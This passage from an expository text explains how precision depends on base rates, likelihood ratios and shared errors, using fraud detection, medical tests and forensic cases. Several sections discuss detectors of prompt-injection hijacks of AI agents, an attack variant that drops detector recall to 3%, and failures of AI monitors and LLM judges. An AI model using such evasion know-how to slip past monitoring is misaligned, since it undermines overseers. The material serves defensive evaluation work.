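The measured precision on the business days was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' theorem predicted. If precision were a fixed property of the detector, the expected value would be 0.955, the average of the figures for the Federal Reserve dates and the first Fridays. Combining the pools gives a precision of 0.41, which doesn't match the figure for any single pool.

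The detector was bad because of a scaling mistake. It flagged two-minute price moves that were more than ten times the size of a typical one-second move. Prices that wander at random typically move about eleven times as far in two minutes as in one second, so ordinary noise crosses that threshold about 36% of the time. The Federal Reserve dates couldn't reveal the mistake because they included no negatives for the detector to flag.

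About 36 of the first Fridays had no employment report, and the detector flagged 11 of those, a false positive rate of roughly 31%. The precision of 91% looks reassuring only because so few of the dates were negative. Converting it to a base rate of 0.105 by the rule above gives a precision of 21%, close to what Huang and colleagues found on the business days.

The prediction of 17.7% is a little less impressive than it looks because it uses the detector's recall on the business days, about 66%, which nobody could have known without the official dates. With the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula gives 23%. That is still much closer to the actual precision than 95.5%, so the main finding doesn't depend on which recall is used.

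Huang and colleagues limit their numbers to one financial instrument, one family of detectors (those that flag large moves) and one kind of official event. They expect the mechanism, but not the magnitudes, to hold for any detector. In their simulation, with a base rate of 2%, the detector with the scaling mistake had a precision of 5%, while a correctly scaled one, with a false positive rate of 0.27%, reached 88% on the same data.

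### Benchmark results at assumed base rates

Most developers have no outside record like the release dates. Some therefore measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set with plenty of positives, then calculate the precision at a base rate they consider realistic. Many skip the calculation. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Where the test sets mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

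They then tested their own detectors. One caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of other sessions, which gave a precision of about 80% on their nearly balanced test set. At an attack rate of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each real one. At 0.1%, it falls to 0.4%.

Software that detects made-up references in scientific papers also loses precision when such references are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a range of language models on this task, using a set in which 54% of the references were wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the wrong references and flagged 5% of the valid ones, a precision of about 92%. If only 2% of references were wrong, its precision would be about 16%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% but flagged 15% of the valid ones, so its precision at the 2% base rate would be about 11%. Gemini's precision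 is higher despite its much lower recall because its likelihood ratio is larger, 9.5 against 5.9.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes the calculation in its evaluation, reporting each model's precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. Half of the benchmark's step-by-step plans are positives, meaning they end in something unethical, such as a professor secretly raising the grades of chosen students. A model sees only the early steps, which look harmless individually, and has to predict whether the plan will end unethically.

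| Model | Recall | Precision at a base rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 86.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 55.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.7% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37.9% | 89.6% |

The researchers set targets of at least 75% recall and 70% precision, and none of these models met both. Gemma3-27B had the best recall and the worst precision. By the conversion rule, its precision of 34.9% corresponds to about 86% on a balanced test set, so a reader who saw only balanced results would have thought it was one of the better monitors. A smaller model, Gemma3-4B, flagged practically every plan in four of the benchmark's five subject areas, so its precision there equalled the base rate of 8%.

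These results have two weaknesses. First, a language model wrote all the plans, so real misconduct may be easier or harder to predict. Second, the 8% base rate is the approximate share of malicious requests among those that people send to chatbots, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this is not the rate at which the models themselves misbehave. If the true rate were 1%, the precision of Gemma3-27B would drop from 35% to about 6%. GPT-5.4 would stay at 100%, but only because it flagged none of the ethical plans in the benchmark. A single false flag would have made its precision depend on the base rate too.

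## How far one flag, or several, should move a belief

When one message in 1,000 is fraudulent, a flag from the fraud detector raises the probability of fraud more than eighty-fold, but only to 8.3%. A posterior probability depends on both the prior and the strength of the evidence, which the likelihood ratio measures separately from the prior.

A detector has two likelihood ratios. The *positive likelihood ratio*, r/f, applies when there is a flag, and the *negative likelihood ratio*, (1 − r)/(1 − f), applies when there is no flag. For the fraud detector, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 90, and the absence of a flag divides them by about ten.

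Neither ratio includes the base rate, so two people who disagree about how common fraud is can both accept the figure of 90 and still reach different conclusions. To settle their disagreement, they need better information about how many of the messages are fraudulent, not further tests of the detector.

A detector can have a strong likelihood ratio when it raises a flag and a weak one when it doesn't. In the HALLMARK test of models that look for made-up references, a flag from Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger evidence than one from Claude Opus 4.7. But when Gemini raised no flag, the odds that a reference was made up only fell to 0.55 of their previous value, while with Claude they fell to 0.11. Someone deciding which references to trust without checking would therefore do better with Claude.

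### Evidence that adds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On a base-10 log scale, a likelihood ratio of 1, which changes nothing, is 0, a ratio of 10 is +1, and a ratio of 0.1 is −1. A base rate of one in 1,000 gives starting log odds of about −3. A flag from the fraud detector adds 1.95, and a missing flag subtracts about 1. Even odds are 0, so one flag provides slightly less than two of the three units needed to reach them.

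The flag adds 1.95 to the base-10 log odds whatever the base rate, but the resulting change in probability varies. The probability rises by 49 percentage points at a base rate of 50% and by about eight at a base rate of one in 1,000.

### A second checker

Suppose the fraud detector's makers pass every flagged message to a checker with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which give it a positive likelihood ratio of 18. If the checker's errors are independent of the detector's, a flag from the checker multiplies the odds of fraud by a further 18, and the probability of fraud rises from 8.3% to 62%.

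Counting the messages gives the same answer. Of a million messages, the detector flags 900 fraudulent and 9,990 honest ones. The checker then flags 810 of those fraudulent messages (90%) and about 500 of the honest ones (5%). Of the about 1,310 messages that both flag, 810 are fraudulent.

Suppose the checker also flags 40% of the honest messages that the detector flags, perhaps because the same features cause both errors. It still flags 810 of the fraudulent messages, but also 3,996 honest ones, so the probability of fraud after two flags is only 17%.

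| Evidence so far | Odds multiplied by | Log odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.00 | 0.1% |
| Detector flags | 90 | −1.05 | 8.3% |
| Checker also flags, errors unrelated | 18 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Checker also flags, repeats 40% of false flags | 2.25 | −0.69 | 17% |

Each of the last two rows starts from the detector's flag. Shared errors also make the checker's disagreement less reassuring. If the checker doesn't flag a message that the detector flagged, the probability of fraud falls to 0.9% with unrelated errors but only to 1.5% with shared ones.

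Nobody could distinguish these two checkers by their separate confusion matrices. A checker that examined all 999,000 honest messages and flagged 5% of them would flag 49,950. Its recall and false positive rate would be the same whether 500 or 3,996 of those coincided with the detector's false flags. Evaluators can get these joint counts only by running the detector and the checker on the same labelled cases.

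### Conditional independence

The calculation that gave 62% assumed *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the true class of a case, one verdict gives no further information about the other. Formally, it requires both of these:

- P(checker flags | positive, detector flagged) = P(checker flags | positive)
- P(checker flags | negative, detector flagged) = P(checker flags | negative)

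We can multiply the two published likelihood ratios only if this assumption holds. Otherwise, the correct multiplier for the checker's flag is the left side of the first line divided by the left side of the second. In the example with shared errors, that is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25.

The condition applies to each true class separately, because the two verdicts are related overall whenever both are better than chance. The checker would flag about 5% of all messages but 12% of those the detector has flagged, because a larger share of the flagged messages are fraudulent. This relationship is harmless, and it is the reason for having a checker.

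*Error correlation* measures the departure from independence within one class. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) defines it as the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer, minus the share expected from multiplying their separate rates. In the example, both systems flag 0.4% of honest messages, whereas independence would predict 0.05%. Because honest messages are so numerous, this difference of 0.35 percentage points lowers the posterior from 62% to 17%.

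The same assumption, conditional independence, comes up when a woman has both a mammogram and a sonogram (an ultrasound image). *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) extends the standard mammography puzzle with a sonogram that has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 7.8%. Two positive results give a probability of cancer of about 51%. In the percentage version, a solver has to assume conditional independence to reach that answer. The version in counts doesn't require the assumption because it gives the number of positive sonograms among women with a positive mammogram: 76 of the 80 with cancer and 74 of the 950 without.

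Evaluators of a second checker can label a few hundred cases that the first detector flagged and run the checker on them. They can then measure its recall and false positive rate on the kind of cases it will face.

### Why checkers share errors

Similar systems tend to fail on the same cases. Two models that learned from overlapping text may both treat an urgent request for money as a sign of fraud, so both may wrongly flag an honest charity appeal. In the extreme case, the same program runs on the same message twice. The second flag is then certain to follow the first whether or not the message is fraudulent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of fraud should stay at 8.3%. Multiplying the odds by 90 again would wrongly raise it to 89%.

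Human reviewers break the condition when they see the first verdict, since knowing that the detector flagged a message may lead them to look for reasons to agree. Similarly, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for experts in England and Wales, says that a colleague's review of an expert's opinion has more value as evidence of consistency if the reviewer doesn't know the original opinion.

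Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. If the checker is unusually accurate on the messages the detector wrongly flags, and repeats only 1% of those flags, its agreement multiplies the odds by 90 instead of 18.

### How often AI judges err together

Developers now often use one language model to judge another's output, and sometimes count the votes of several judges. The more often the judges make the same errors, the less evidence the extra votes add.

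In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

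This measure uses only cases that both models get wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always match, so for a detector and a checker we need to know how often both are wrong at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 items, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators.

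The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges this gives about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

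All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculated that this figure would be about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent. A unanimous verdict therefore justified odds of about 10 to 1 that the answer was right, whereas assuming independence would have given about 5,000 to 1.

Choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

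The 40% overlap in the fraud example corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 among honest messages, about the lowest that Kohli found for any pair. At a correlation of 0.39, the checker would repeat roughly 90% of the detector's false flags, and its agreement would add almost no evidence. This comparison is rough, because Kohli's judges were wrong much more often than the detector is and Kohli pooled all the true classes.

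Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result. On the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found similar behaviour in newer models than those in Kohli's panel. They compared language models with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite this difference, when a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

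Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated what would happen if a decision model handled the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to a cheap language model. Even with the best cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Here too, the human labels may account for part of the overlap. The judges mostly gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

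### Likelihood ratios in court

Many forensic scientists now separate evidence from prior belief in the same way and report only the evidence. An expert who compares a shoe mark with a suspect's shoe says how much more probable the findings would be if that shoe had made the mark than if another had. The judge or jury supplies the prior from everything else in the case. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute had worked this way since 2010, and a European network was introducing the same approach in nearly sixty laboratories.

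In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator prefers a numerical ratio where there are enough data. Experts can also use a scale of phrases, which describes findings as "more probable" under one account when the ratio is between 10 and 100, and "much more probable" when it is in the hundreds. The fraud detector's flag has a ratio of 90, so its phrase would be "more probable". The Regulator also warns that experts risk counting the same evidence twice if they combine findings as if they were independent.

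Experts leave the posterior to the court because they don't know the rest of the evidence. The Regulator wants their reports to state that findings can be more probable under one account without that account being more likely. Ignoring this is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, the courtroom version of the inverse fallacy. With the fraud detector, the same mistake is to reason that because a flag is 90 times as probable for a fraudulent message as for an honest one, the odds are 90 to 1 that a flagged message is fraudulent. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds are about 11 to 1 that it is honest.

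### The case of Sally Clark

In November 1999, a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Clark* (2003). The jury had heard that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million.

Dawid, a statistician who wrote a statement on the case, explained how the figure of 1 in 73 million was calculated. A study had put the rate of cot death at 1 in 8,543 births for families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. Squaring 8,543 gives about 73 million. Squaring is valid only if a first cot death does not change the probability of a second, but siblings share genes and a home. If a second death were ten times as probable after a first, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million.

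Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Some newspapers reported the figure of 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, which the Royal Statistical Society (2002) called a serious error of logic. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders of infants by their mother, and the jury needed to compare the two. If such murders happened in one family in 500 million, two natural deaths would be about seven times as probable as two murders before any medical evidence, even using the 1 in 73 million figure.

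The Court of Appeal freed Clark in January 2003 for a different reason. The prosecution had not disclosed a microbiology report indicating that the younger boy probably died of a bacterial infection. According to the Law Gazette's report *Court of Appeal*, the judges also thought the statistic was very likely "grossly overstated". They would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistical evidence alone, according to *Practice and Procedure*, a digest from a London solicitors' association.

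### Objections to reporting likelihood ratios

The most practical objection is that jurors don't use the ratios as intended. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that measured people's odds before and after they heard a ratio. People told that the ratio was one million often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten. In one experiment, 17% of participants who received no explanation of likelihood ratios answered as if they had committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 13% of those who received one.

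In one study, 64% of participants who read that the findings gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution treated this as evidence for the defence, compared with 13% of those who saw a number instead.

Some of this caution may be reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons, a reported match can't have a likelihood ratio above 1,000, however rare the matching features are. Many of the experiments also asked about guilt, which depends on more than whether a trace came from the suspect. Morrison and colleagues still favour likelihood ratios, but they conclude that existing research doesn't show how best to present them.

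Other critics object to the numbers themselves, because experts without good data sometimes estimate the probabilities from experience. When researchers asked handwriting examiners how common certain features are, the examiners' estimates were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. To address this, the Regulator requires experts who rely on experience alone to say so, and forbids anyone from turning their verbal conclusion back into a number.

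Some statisticians also question whether an expert can supply a likelihood ratio for someone else to use. The ratio in Bayes' theorem is specific to the person whose belief is changing, so a juror who doubts the expert's data or methods should use a different one. On this view, the expert's ratio is evidence for the juror to assess.

Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, raises the legal question of whether this kind of reporting infringes the presumption of innocence. The presumption can't mean a prior of zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of zero. A juror who follows the method therefore has to start from some positive probability of guilt, and the expert's report doesn't give that number.

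The size of a ratio also depends on the alternative that the expert considers. When a suspect says nothing, the expert may have to use the alternative that he simply didn't do it, and the Regulator notes that this tends to make the ratio as large as possible. The fraud detector's ratio of 90 is limited in the same way, because it depends on which honest messages its makers collected to compare with the fraudulent ones.

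## When recall and the false positive rate change too

Converting a precision to a new base rate means replacing b while keeping r and f at their measured values. This is valid only if, within each class, the cases the classifier is used on resemble the test cases. Fraud may be rarer at a bank than in the fraud detector's test, but if the bank applies the detector's likelihood ratio of 90 to its own messages, it assumes that its fraudulent messages are like the 1,000 the makers collected and that its honest ones are like the makers' 1,000 honest ones.

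*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) uses the term *label shift* for a change that satisfies this *constancy assumption*. Positives become more or less common, as a disease does with the seasons, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. The conversion requires only that the share of each class scoring above the threshold stay the same, even if the cases change in other ways. But there is seldom a reason to expect those shares to stay the same when the cases have changed.

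### Why the two rates look fixed

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the usual argument that recall and the false positive rate stay constant when prevalence changes. Their example is a blood test for prostate cancer, adjusted for prostate size, in 2,162 men who had a biopsy. The test flagged 98% of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer and 84% of the others. Monaghan and colleagues then imagine another 2,162 men, of whom 10 or 1,000 have such a cancer. They see no reason for either percentage to change, because the test and its threshold are the same.

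The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the assumption that a group with fewer positives contains the same kinds of men. The men in the study had moderately raised levels of the protein the test measures, and doctors had sent them for a biopsy. A group in which only 10 men have significant cancer would probably include many whom no doctor had reason to suspect, and the test might flag far fewer than 84% of those without cancer. Monaghan and colleagues concede in a parenthesis that population factors can make the rates vary with prevalence, but treat this as an advanced topic.

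Huang and colleagues state that the recall and false positive rate of the economic news detector described earlier carry over from one pool of dates to another. Their counts support this for the false positive rate, which was about 31% on first Fridays and 35% on the later business days. Recall, however, was 90% for Federal Reserve announcements, 68% for employment reports and 66% for inflation reports. A likely explanation is that random price movements are much the same on any quiet day, whereas the three kinds of news move prices by different amounts.

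### Why the base rate changed matters

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against expecting the two rates to survive a change in the base rate when the features cause the class. Their example is a golfer who plays only if the weather is pleasant and the day is free. Suppose a classifier looks only at the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day, and that the weather and the golfer's diary are unrelated. It catches every golf day, so its recall is always 100%. Its false positive rate depends on why golf becomes more common:

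| | Pleasant days | Free days | Base rate of golf | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| The weather improves | 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| The golfer has fewer commitments | 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 80% |

In both of the lower rows, the base rate rises from 25% to 40% and the conversion rule predicts a precision of 67%. That prediction is too high in one row and too low in the other.

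In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (2005), Fawcett and Flach accept this but point out that in many problems the class causes the features. An infection causes fever and coughing, so an epidemic produces more patients with the same symptoms, unless the organism mutates. An ageing heating element in a factory spoils more fluorescent tubes, but each spoiled tube looks like the earlier ones. In such cases recall and the false positive rate can stay constant while the base rate changes.

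Fraud mostly belongs to this second type, since a message is suspicious because a fraudster wrote it. But in mobile phone fraud, the legitimate users include business customers, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. Fawcett and Flach point out, as Webb and Ting had before them, that if one group grows faster than the others, the false positive rate can change even though nobody behaves differently.

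### The false positive rate as an average

Suppose the honest messages in the fraud detector's test were of two kinds. Easy ones, such as newsletters and family news, look nothing like fraud, and the detector flags 0.5% of them. Hard ones, such as genuine requests for urgent payment, look a lot like it, and the detector flags 10.5%. The overall false positive rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares. If 5% of the honest messages are hard, it is

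0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%

which is the published figure. A bank with many business customers might find that 15% of its honest messages are hard, and the same sum then gives 2%. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a recall of 90%, this difference in *case mix* halves the precision:

| Hard share of honest messages | False positive rate | False flags per million messages | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision |
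|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 4,995 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 5% | 1% | 9,990 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 15% | 2% | 19,980 | 45 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 54,945 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 104,895 | 8.6 | 0.9% |

Recall is also an average over the kinds of fraud in the data. If the detector catches 95% of mass-produced fraud and 45% of fraud tailored to its victim, its recall is 90% when a tenth of the fraud is tailored and 70% when half of it is. With a false positive rate of 1%, this drop in recall lowers precision only from 8.3% to 6.5%, but it triples the number of missed frauds. Precision is more sensitive to the mix of negatives because false positive rates are usually small, and an increase of one percentage point can double them.

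Test sets often contain too few hard negatives because easy ones are simpler to collect. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) reports false positive rates by kind of negative for programs that match company names to corporate families. One common text-matching method wrongly matched none of the randomly chosen negatives, but 4.6% of those that shared a distinctive word and 3.2% of those that would pass a preliminary filter for similar names. In practice such a program runs after the filter, so few of the pairs it processes are like the randomly chosen ones.

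### The spectrum effect in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein examined this problem in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), which asked why many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. One reason was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of patients, which can make both recall and specificity look better than they are. Another was that the people who interpreted the test and those who made the true diagnosis had not always worked independently. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that avoiding these faults might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two tests that later disappointed, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with some cancers.

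The variation in a test's performance between groups of patients became known as *spectrum bias*, or the *spectrum effect*. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured it for a dipstick test for urinary infections. Clinicians examined 366 patients and estimated each one's probability of infection before seeing any result. The dipstick detected 92% of the infections in patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, and 56% of those in the other patients. The second figure is imprecise, but the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is 79%, below the first figure's lower limit of 82%.

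The prior and the likelihood ratio can therefore depend on the same facts. Characteristic symptoms make an infection more probable and also make the dipstick more likely to detect it. A doctor who uses the 92% recall for a patient with few symptoms will be too reassured by a clear dipstick. The chance of missing an infection in that group is 44% instead of 8%, so a clear result is about five times weaker evidence against infection, if the false positive rates are similar.

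*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses simulations to explain how recall and the false positive rate can change. Each simulated person has a true value of some quantity, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value is at least 7. The test measures the value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to 7. Its recall and false positive rate therefore depend on how many people have true values close to 7.

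In one simulation, the whole population shifted up or down. As the disease became rarer, recall fell and specificity rose, each by up to about 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. In the other, the healthy and the ill formed two separate clusters, with few people near the line between them. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% in the first simulation, but 98% and 1% in the second. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 17 in the first and 98 in the second, even though the measurement error and base rate were the same.

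The second pattern can arise when researchers recruit the ill from a hospital and the healthy from elsewhere. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary family doctor with two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that recall and specificity were both 97%. The other tested the general population and found a recall of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If the doctor correctly uses a base rate of 10%, the first report implies that 78% of flagged patients have a bacterial infection, while the second implies 50%.

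Surveys of published studies have found that the rates often vary with prevalence. One analysis of 23 meta-analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a statistically significant association in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, while recall followed no clear pattern. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,909 studies. The odds of correctly flagging an ill patient were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies where the disease was most common as in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high.

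By these odds, a test that catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy where a disease is rare would catch about 85% and wrongly flag about 19% where it is common. A doctor who applied the 85% and 19% in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill would calculate a precision of 19%, when the clinic's own rates would give 30%. This underestimates the precision, whereas the family doctor's conversion overestimated it. Both surveys left out studies that recruited the ill and the healthy separately. The makers of the fraud detector built their test set that way, so its published rates are more likely to overstate its performance.

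These associations don't show that prevalence itself affects a test. Testing an extra healthy person doesn't change the result of someone who is ill. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for other differences, such as how sick the patients are and how they were referred. They could not examine most of these differences directly, and only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied their data discussed the spectrum effect.

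### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Abbasi and colleagues' detector of hijacked agents reached a precision of only 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%. They also changed the kinds of cases that detectors faced. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads. The detectors examine the record of a finished session, which lists the tools the agent used, and send suspicious sessions to an analyst.

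The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 sessions written by a language model, including 5,536 hijacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 failed attacks. They fixed each detector's threshold in advance at the score that flagged 80% of the hijacked training sessions. The detector with 7.6% precision was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used the agent's choice of tools and features such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen hijacked session had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen negative.

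The detector's false positive rate depended heavily on the kind of negative:

| Negatives in the test | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing ordinary negatives with hard ones reduces precision as much as lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would.

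The rates also changed when the agent used tools that were missing from the detectors' training data. The researchers simulated this by hiding tool names during testing. With every name hidden, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression, and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. The cause was mostly technical, because the models had never learned how to handle an unknown tool. When the researchers also hid some names during training, the neural network's false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

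The detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which supplied recorded sessions from five commercial language models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 harmless. The logistic regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so its flags should not change an analyst's belief about whether a session was hijacked. The other detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors of the same types reached 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo sessions, so hijacked and harmless sessions can be told apart.

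This happened partly because the detectors had learned quirks of the benchmark. One that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but flagged nothing on AgentDojo. Its strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did better. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and the researchers did not train it on either benchmark. Its ranking remained good on AgentDojo, but its false positive rate differed greatly between the benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31% of the negatives on AgentDrift, while its recall was close to 88% on both. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 23 on AgentDojo and 2.8 on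 AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

AgentDrift is synthetic, and the two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definitions of a hijack, so we can't tell from the study which difference made the detectors perform worse. A company moving a detector between two similar agents might see much smaller changes. The researchers also built most of the detectors themselves, so the results don't measure how well published products perform.

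### Opponents who adapt

Fraudsters and hackers, unlike diseases, can study a detector and change what they do to avoid it. Recall measured on old attacks is the share caught when attackers weren't trying to avoid that detector. When Abbasi and colleagues altered a feature that attackers control, the recall of their logistic regression fell from 77% to 3%, though they did not check whether the altered attacks would still work. Only one of the eleven evaluations they reviewed had tested against attackers who adapt.

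The people running a detector may not notice when its recall falls. If fraudsters learn to avoid the fraud detector and its recall drops from 90% to 30%, then at a base rate of one in 1,000 it still flags 10,290 messages per million, compared with 10,890 before. The total drops by less than 6% because more than 90% of the flags were already false. Meanwhile, the number of missed frauds per million messages rises from 100 to 700, and precision falls from 8.3% to 2.9%.

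### Measuring the rates where they apply

One remedy is for developers to report rates by kind of case. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the mix of negatives behind every precision figure, along with the false positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each kind of attack. A user who knows her own mix can then calculate the average that applies to her, as in the example with easy and hard messages. This works only if the kinds capture the differences that matter and each kind has enough cases to estimate its rates. In that example, the fraud detector's test would have contained about 50 hard messages, and the detector would have flagged about five of them.

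Another approach is to build the test set from cases like those the classifier will meet in use. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise developing and evaluating medical tests in the population that will receive them or, failing that, in a group as similar as possible. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, tried to do this for software that looks for early abnormal growths in images of the oesophagus. The developers' training images came from two Dutch hospitals, but the test images came from 12 centres, and the organisers scored the software with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several of the 11 entries separated the two classes well, yet precision was low for most of them. All the images came from the same make of endoscope, so the test doesn't measure how the software would perform with another.

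Users can also label a sample of their own cases. If the bank's investigators check 500 randomly chosen flags, the share that turn out to be fraudulent estimates precision directly, without any assumption about b, r or f. They can estimate the false positive rate almost as easily from a random sample of all messages, because nearly every message is honest.

Recall is much harder to measure this way. At a base rate of one in 1,000, only about one unflagged message in 9,900 is fraudulent, so the investigators would have to read about 99,000 of them to find ten misses. Their labelling mistakes also matter more when fraud is rare. If they wrongly label one honest message in 1,000 as fraudulent, that adds one message to the 1,000 frauds in the balanced test set, and the measured recall barely changes. Among a million of the bank's messages, the same error rate adds 999 messages to the 1,000 real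 frauds. The detector flags only about ten of those 999, so its measured recall drops from 90% to about 46%, although its true recall is the same. The bank can avoid most of this error by having a second investigator review the roughly 2,000 messages that the first labelled fraudulent.

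## Which base rate applies to the case that was flagged

A bank can label 500 of its flagged messages to learn how often its flags are right. If the answer is 8.3%, that frequency describes the flagged messages as a group. An employee who opens one of them should have an 8.3% degree of belief that the flag is right only if she knows nothing that distinguishes that message from the others. Usually she does know something. For example, she may see that it came from the customer's sister or from an address created that morning.

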